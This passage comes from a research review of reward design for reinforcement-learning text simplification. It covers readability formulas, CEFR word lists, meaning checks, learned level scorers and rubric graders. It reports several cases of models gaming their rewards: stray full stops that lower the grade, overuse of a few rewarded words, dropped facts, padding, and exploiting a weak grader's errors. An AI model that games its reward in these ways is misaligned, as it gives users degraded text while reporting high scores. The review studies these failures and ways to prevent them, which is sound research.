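The drafts have the same average score, but draft B has a higher product because it keeps twice as much content. A product depends on the percentage change in each part, so halving the content halves the reward, and another part must double to make up for it.

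A smaller loss is easy to offset. If the content score falls from 0.75 to 0.64, raising simplicity by about 17 percent restores the reward. The results on 500 Newsela paragraphs suggest that the model made trades like this. The Lexile score was not part of the reward.

| Version | Flesch-Kincaid grade lowered | Lexile lowered | Words kept | Content score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsela's editors | 87% | 79% | 92% | 0.754 |
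| Model trained on examples | 68% | 52% | 90% | 0.894 |
| *Keep it Simple* | 100% | 72% | 85% | 0.640 |

The trained model lowered the Flesch-Kincaid grade of every paragraph, but it lowered the Lexile score less often than the editors did and kept less of the content. The product reward therefore did not prevent the model from losing more content than good simplification requires. Laban and colleagues suggest that a stricter length limit could reduce this loss.

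Their experiments with parts of the reward removed show which failures the product did prevent. Without the fluency part, the model filled its sentences with stray full stops, the same trick Tanprasert and Kauchak used by hand to lower the grade. Without the content part, its version of a story about the Curiosity rover left out the rover's 3,000 days on Mars and never named the planet.

Laban and colleagues also tested readers, which few studies of readability rewards have done. Online workers read short news articles and answered five multiple-choice questions about each, trying again until every answer was right. The researchers analysed 244 submissions.

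| Version | Average time | Attempts | Speed, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 174 seconds | 4.2 | 1.00 |
| Newsela's editors | 163 seconds | 5.1 | 1.15 |
| *Keep it Simple* | 143 seconds | 4.1 | 1.06 |

Readers of the model's versions finished 18 percent faster than readers of the originals and needed about as many attempts, so the model must have kept most of the tested facts. Much of the gain in speed came from the texts being shorter. After adjusting for length, the editors' versions gave a larger improvement than the model's.

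The guardrail for names and numbers misses errors that add no new name or number. In one article, a library manager says "We didn't used to do videos a lot", which implies that the library now makes more of them. The model's version, "We didn't do videos a lot", loses that implication. Laban and colleagues call this guardrail rudimentary and say that their models still produced false statements.

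### Content as the goal and the request as a limit

The second older idea gives content and the user's request different roles. Chan, Wang and King (2021), in *Controllable Summarization with Constrained Markov Decision Process*, rewarded a summariser for resembling a human-written summary and treated the user's request as a constraint. For readability, the same approach would look like this:

maximise average content, subject to average gap from the requested FRE ≤ c

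Training turns the constraint into a penalty with an adjustable weight, usually written λ:

content − λ × (gap − c)

While the gap is larger than c, the program raises λ, which makes the penalty heavier. When the gap is smaller, λ falls, possibly to zero. The developer chooses a tolerable gap instead of guessing a weight, which proved awkward when researchers added content and readability rewards together.

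This could have prevented the loss of information in the news study at a requested FRE of 50, where the supervised baseline's average gap was already below 10 points. With c set to 10 and a separate λ for each requested level, the λ for 50 would have fallen to zero and the model would have trained on content alone.

At a requested score of 90, the constraint would help much less, because the baseline's gap there was more than twice the limit of 10. The program would keep raising λ until the gap fell to 10, however much content the summaries lost. Making readability the goal and a minimum amount of content the constraint instead offers more protection where the loss is greatest.

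Chan, Wang and King tested their method on length, the names a summary covers and abstractiveness (how far the summary departs from the source's wording), according to the survey *Controllable Text Summarization* (2023), but not on readability. Nobody seems to have applied the method to a readability formula since. RLDE comes closest, because it rewards readability and penalises text that falls below a threshold for preserving meaning. But its penalty weights stay at 2.0 and 1.5 throughout training, whereas a constrained method would raise them for as long as the edited text fell short.

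## Replacing the formula with word lists, meaning checks and learned level scores

Some researchers keep the readability formula and add limits and penalties to try to reduce its harmful effects. Others reward a different measure instead. Three simplification systems from 2026 do this, using vocabulary lists for language learners, a comparison with human simplifications, and a model that estimates a text's level.

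### Words on a learner's list

The Common European Framework of Reference (CEFR) divides language ability into six levels, from A1 for beginners to C2 for the most advanced. Lists of English words exist for each level, so a program can reward a model for using words that a learner at that level should know.

Li, Arase and Crespi (2025), in *Aligning Sentence Simplification with ESL Learner's Proficiency for Language Acquisition*, trained a small model with PPO. The plain version of their reward gave one point for each listed word and 1.5 for each phrase. After a few training steps, the model used only a small set of common words that had already earned it points.

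They fixed this by reducing the reward for overused words. The reward for a listed word is 1 while its share p of all matches is below 1/m, where m is the number of entries on the list. Above that, the reward is e^(−αp), where α sets how fast it shrinks. The list for A1 and A2 has about 1,100 entries, so the reward starts to shrink once a word makes up roughly one match in a thousand. Each word above the target level subtracts a point.

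With this change, the share of words from the beginners' list rose from 25 to 30 percent, and the share from the advanced list rose from 4 to 19 percent. The model also used a wider range of listed words.

A reward that counts matches can still grow with text length. In *Right at My Level*, Jeong, Park and Yu (2026) avoid this by rewarding the share of suitable words. Their system, Re-RIGHT, simplifies Wikipedia passages in four languages.

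| Language | Scale | Levels | Words with a level |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | CEFR | 6 | 9,413 |
| Japanese | JLPT | 5 | 14,146 |
| Korean | TOPIK | 6 | 9,357 |
| Chinese | HSK | 7 | 10,870 |

### The three rewards in Re-RIGHT

A single model with four billion parameters, trained with GRPO, handles all four languages and every level. Its reward is

2 × vocabulary + meaning + coherence

- Vocabulary is the share of the draft's content words at or below the target level, minus the same share in the original. The program leaves out names and function words such as "the", and it treats any word missing from the lists as too hard.
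- Meaning compares the two texts sentence by sentence. A program matches each original sentence with one to four sentences of the draft, and a small model judges whether each side follows from the other. The pair scores 1 if both directions hold, 0.5 if only one does and 0 if neither does. The reward is the average score, and a draft with fewer sentences than the original gets 0.
- Coherence starts from a rating c between 0 and 1, which a larger model gives for how natural the draft is. The reward is max(0, 1 − ((1 − c) / 0.4)²) − 0.05 × J. J measures how many of the original's too-hard words the draft still contains, so it discourages copying. Before that deduction, a rating of 0.9 earns 0.94, a rating of 0.7 earns 0.44, and a rating of 0.6 or less earns nothing.

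Subtracting the original's vocabulary share makes no difference in GRPO, because every draft in a group starts from the same original.

The vocabulary reward has no term for sentence length, so adding full stops does not directly raise it. A model can still raise it by cutting content or adding filler. If 60 of a draft's 100 content words are at or below the target level, deleting ten hard words raises the share from 60 to 67 percent. Adding 20 easy words that give no new information raises it by the same amount.

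### Removing one reward at a time

Jeong and colleagues retrained the model without the meaning reward and then without the coherence reward. The scores run from 0 to 100 and are averages over all languages and levels.

| Version | Vocabulary share | Meaning | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 59.2 | 69.5 | 88.7 |
| All three rewards | 76.0 | 80.6 | 83.1 |
| No meaning reward | 84.0 | 52.7 | 83.1 |
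| No coherence reward | 88.6 | 79.4 | 54.6 |

Removing either reward harmed only the quality it measured. Without the meaning reward, coherence stayed at 83.1 but the meaning score fell well below its starting point, so the model wrote natural sentences that no longer matched the original. Without the coherence reward, the meaning score barely changed, but the coherence score fell into the range that the rating instructions define as clearly machine-generated text.

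With all three rewards, both the vocabulary share and the meaning score ended higher than they started, so by this measure the model could use easier words without losing meaning. But the meaning score should rise, because the model was trained on the same kind of score, and no human evaluators checked the result.

The gain over prompting was also uneven. The next table gives the vocabulary share at the easiest level of each language. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemma 3 12B, both Google models, received only an instruction.

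| Easiest level | Original | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemma 3 12B | Re-RIGHT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 20.2 | 49.6 | 57.0 | 57.7 |
| Japanese | 20.6 | 42.3 | 40.2 | 49.4 |
| Korean | 19.5 | 38.3 | 36.7 | 45.0 |
| Chinese | 19.1 | 42.6 | 34.8 | 60.0 |

In English, prompting a model three times the size did almost as well as training, but training helped much more in the other languages. Even so, more than four in ten content words in the English A1 texts were above A1. According to research cited by Jeong and colleagues, learners need to know 95 to 98 percent of the words in a text to read it fluently, although that figure also counts function words, which most beginners know.

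### What the meaning check misses

A sentence that loses a detail usually scores 0.5, because the original implies the simpler version but not the reverse. In a passage of ten sentences and 100 content words, one such sentence lowers the meaning reward by 0.05. If the model lost the detail by replacing three hard words with vaguer easy ones, the vocabulary share rises by 0.03, which counts double, so the total rises by 0.01. Each additional hard word replaced this way in the same sentence adds 0.02 without lowering the meaning reward further, as long as the original still implies the result.

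One of Jeong and colleagues' examples is an article about Julius Neubronner, a German apothecary who fitted pigeons with cameras. All six English versions call him "a man" or "a German man", including the one for C2 readers, who should have no trouble with "apothecary". The word is probably missing from the word list, in which case the program treats it as too hard for everyone. The B1 version also wrongly describes the camera, which had a time delay, as one that "worked slowly".

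In another example, the A1 text about the astronaut Judith Resnik says she died in the "Space Shuttle Challenger problem". Jeong and colleagues present this text as a grammatical failure, but replacing "disaster" with "problem" also loses the point of the sentence. They also print a Korean passage that came out identical at the easiest and hardest levels, the same failure as in the news summariser.

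### A score that rises with extra text

SARI compares the words a system keeps, adds and deletes with those in a human simplification, and does not estimate difficulty. In *Reinforcement Learning for improving Large Language Models' Catalan text simplification capabilities*, Ayguadé Domingo, Bott and Saggion (2026) trained IberianLLM-7B with GRPO, using a reward based on SARI because no tested measure for Catalan works without a human simplification.

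Before any reinforcement learning, this model often kept writing until it reached the length limit. The over-long answers frequently had a higher SARI than the same answers cut short. Extra words lower SARI's deletion component but give the model more chances to match words in the human version. Training on SARI alone would probably have reinforced this behaviour. Training on a grade formula had the opposite effect on scientific abstracts, which shrank to a sentence or two.

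The researchers added two penalties to prevent this:

reward = max(0, SARI / 100 − copying penalty) × length factor

The copying penalty is 0.5 if the model returns the original sentence unchanged and the human version differs from it. The untrained model's average SARI was around 48 on one test set, so this penalty cancels the reward for a typical draft. The length factor is 1 if the draft is at most five words longer than the human version. For longer drafts, it is e^(−4 × extra words / length of the human version). The table shows the length factor for a human version of 20 words.

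| Words in the draft | Length factor |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 |
| 25 | 1.00 |
| 26 | 0.30 |
| 30 | 0.14 |
| 40 | 0.02 |

A draft loses 70 percent of its reward once it has six extra words. During training, the share of drafts that triggered this length penalty fell from almost 50 percent to between 0 and 5 percent.

The penalty works in only one direction, so a draft half as long as the human version loses no reward except through a lower SARI score. The training data gives some protection against lost content, because the researchers used ASSET, a collection of mild simplifications written by online workers, and removed pairs whose sentences differed too much in meaning.

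They trained separate versions of the model on the English data and on its Catalan and Spanish translations, then tested them all in Catalan.

| Test set | Before training | Trained on Catalan | Trained on Spanish | Trained on English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASSET, in Catalan | 47.75 | 50.42 | 49.77 | 50.41 |
| iDEM, expert simplifications | 43.31 | 42.82 | 42.47 | 44.50 |

Every version gained two to three points on ASSET. Some of that gain may come from overlap, because the same original sentence can appear in both the training and test data with different human-written versions. iDEM has no such overlap, and only the English-trained model improved significantly there, by 1.19 points (95 percent confidence interval 0.18 to 2.20).

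These gains are in the score the models trained on, and Ayguadé Domingo and colleagues acknowledge that SARI agrees poorly with human judgement. They did not have people rate the texts, so the clearest result is that the models learned to stop.

### A learned score for the reader's level

A model trained on texts of known difficulty can account for grammar and word choice together. Mustakova and Sorokin (2026), in *CEFR-oriented Russian Text Simplification Using Reinforcement Learning*, used such a scorer to adapt YandexGPT-5-Lite, a Russian model with eight billion parameters, for learners at levels A1, A2 and B1.

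The scorer was trained on 1,101 texts to reproduce the ratings of Textometr, a tool that calculates a text's level from its features. On new texts, the scorer was off by half a level on average.

The training method is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). It uses pairs of texts and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the rejected one. This is not reinforcement learning in the strict sense, because all the pairs exist before training starts and no program scores the model's new drafts. For each original text and level, the untrained model wrote up to seven versions, and the scorer's ratings determined which were preferred and rejected. The researchers tried four rules:

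- Rule v0 prefers the version closest to the middle of the target level and rejects the one farthest away.
- Rule v1 prefers the easiest version for A1 and rejects the hardest. For B1 it does the reverse, and for A2 it follows v0.
- Rule v2 changes v1 for A2 only. It prefers versions slightly above the middle of the level and mostly rejects ones that are too easy.
- Rule v3 changes v1 for B1 only. It rejects a mixture of versions that are too easy and too hard.

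The table gives the percentage of outputs that the scorer placed at the requested level, averaged over textbook passages and science news. The last row shows the final model, which was trained on the v3 pairs plus an equal number of science pairs.

| Training pairs | A1 | A2 | B1 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.8 | 67.2 | 56.8 | 52.3 |
| v0 | 32.7 | 65.2 | 56.5 | 51.5 |
| v1 | 83.2 | 78.6 | 30.1 | 64.0 |
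| v2 | 85.6 | 47.7 | 32.2 | 55.2 |
| v3 | 83.5 | 76.9 | 58.1 | 72.8 |
| v3 plus science texts | 100.0 | 94.7 | 66.8 | 87.15 |

Always preferring the hardest version for B1 taught the model to write text that was too difficult, and its accuracy at that level fell by almost half. Rejecting both versions that were too hard and versions that were too easy fixed this.

For A1, however, the preferred text under every rule after v0 is the easiest version available. No level lies below A1, so the model never learns from the pairs that a text can be too easy. The scorer's input is also only the simplified text, so the choice of pairs doesn't account for content missing from the original.

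### Human ratings at the easiest level

The scorer counted every A1 output as a success. Three native speakers with a background in linguistics then rated 60 outputs, 20 at each level, on a scale from 1 to 5. Adequacy means the text keeps the core content and adds nothing false.

| | A1 | A2 | B1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy, textbook passages | 3.53 | 4.87 | 4.87 |
| Adequacy, science news | 3.53 | 4.75 | 4.93 |
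| Fluency, textbook passages | 3.08 | 4.88 | 4.87 |
| Fluency, science news | 3.30 | 4.27 | 4.92 |
| Words per sentence, all test texts | 3.5 | 6.0 | 9.4 |

Adequacy was nearly perfect at A2 and B1 but more than a point lower at A1, where sentences averaged 3.5 words, compared with 17.8 in the originals. The scorer rated all the science texts written for A1 as A1, but a separate annotator still found their grammar 0.6 of a level too hard on average.

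In one original text, researchers took 500 photographs. The B1 and A2 versions keep the number, but the A1 version has "many photos", although a beginner can read "500". In another original, houses stood close together because land in the city was expensive. The A1 version reads "The city is expensive. The houses are close together", which changes the claim about land and drops the causal link.

Some loss is unavoidable at A1, where a learner knows very few words. Mustakova and Sorokin did not have anyone rate the untrained model's A1 texts, so the ratings do not show how much of the loss training added. Only 9 percent of the untrained model's outputs on science news were at A1, which makes a fair comparison difficult. The researchers also warn that the same scorer chose the training pairs and measured the results, so the 87.15 percent may partly reflect the model's adaptation to the scorer.

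A judge that sees the original can catch some of these losses. Wu, Arase and Nagata (2025), in *Edit Policy-Aligned Text Simplification*, also trained models on preference pairs, but a language model chose the pairs using written rules about which edits to make. One rule favours simpler words and leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged. A judge with that instruction can reject a version for an unnecessary deletion, which a scorer that measures only difficulty cannot detect.

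### Many criteria and a strong grader

Developers now train models on rubrics, which can cover many qualities at once. A rubric lists weighted criteria for each question, such as "Lists at least three symptoms of X". A grader model marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets. Such a rubric would probably protect much of the content that a readability formula encourages a model to drop.

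Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested how reliable rubrics are in training. The team at Scale AI, which supplies training data, used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions and compared a weak grader, GPT-4o mini, with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models from early 2026 checked the graders' marks. On medical questions, the weak grader agreed with the panel on 83 percent of criteria and the strong one on 92 percent.

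Training with the weak grader reinforced its mistakes. Of the medical criteria that this grader marked as newly met, the share that all three panel models rejected rose from 39 to 65 percent during training. With the strong grader, the share stayed between 15 and 21 percent.

The researchers then tested whether the model trained with the strong grader gave better answers overall. The panel compared its answers to 500 medical questions with the original model's, once with the rubric and once without it. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of questions with the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4 percent without it. The table gives the panel's ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

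| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The likely cause is that about 90 percent of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, while only 8.6 percent penalised errors or unwanted content. Only 3.6 percent went to criteria that required the grader to check whether the answer was true. The average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778. Longer answers met more criteria, but they also made more claims, and more of those were false.

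On medical questions, the strong grader limited the fall in overall quality to 0.95 points, compared with 2.26 with the weak grader, as judged by GPT-5.4 alone. But even a perfect grader would reward a padded answer if the rubric had no criterion against padding.

The evidence is limited because all the judges were models and each setting had one training run. When judging without the rubric, the panel was also instructed to score a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one, which favoured the original model's style to some extent. Mahmoud and colleagues did not train on a rubric with more weight on errors and padding, which would have tested their explanation directly.

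Researchers have since looked for ways to detect or limit this problem. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) add known biases to a grader to see when a model starts to exploit them. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out a random part of the rubric at each training step so that the model cannot optimise one fixed list, but this does not add criteria the rubric lacks. *RubricArmor* (2026) comes closer to addressing missing criteria by repairing faults in the rubric before training starts.
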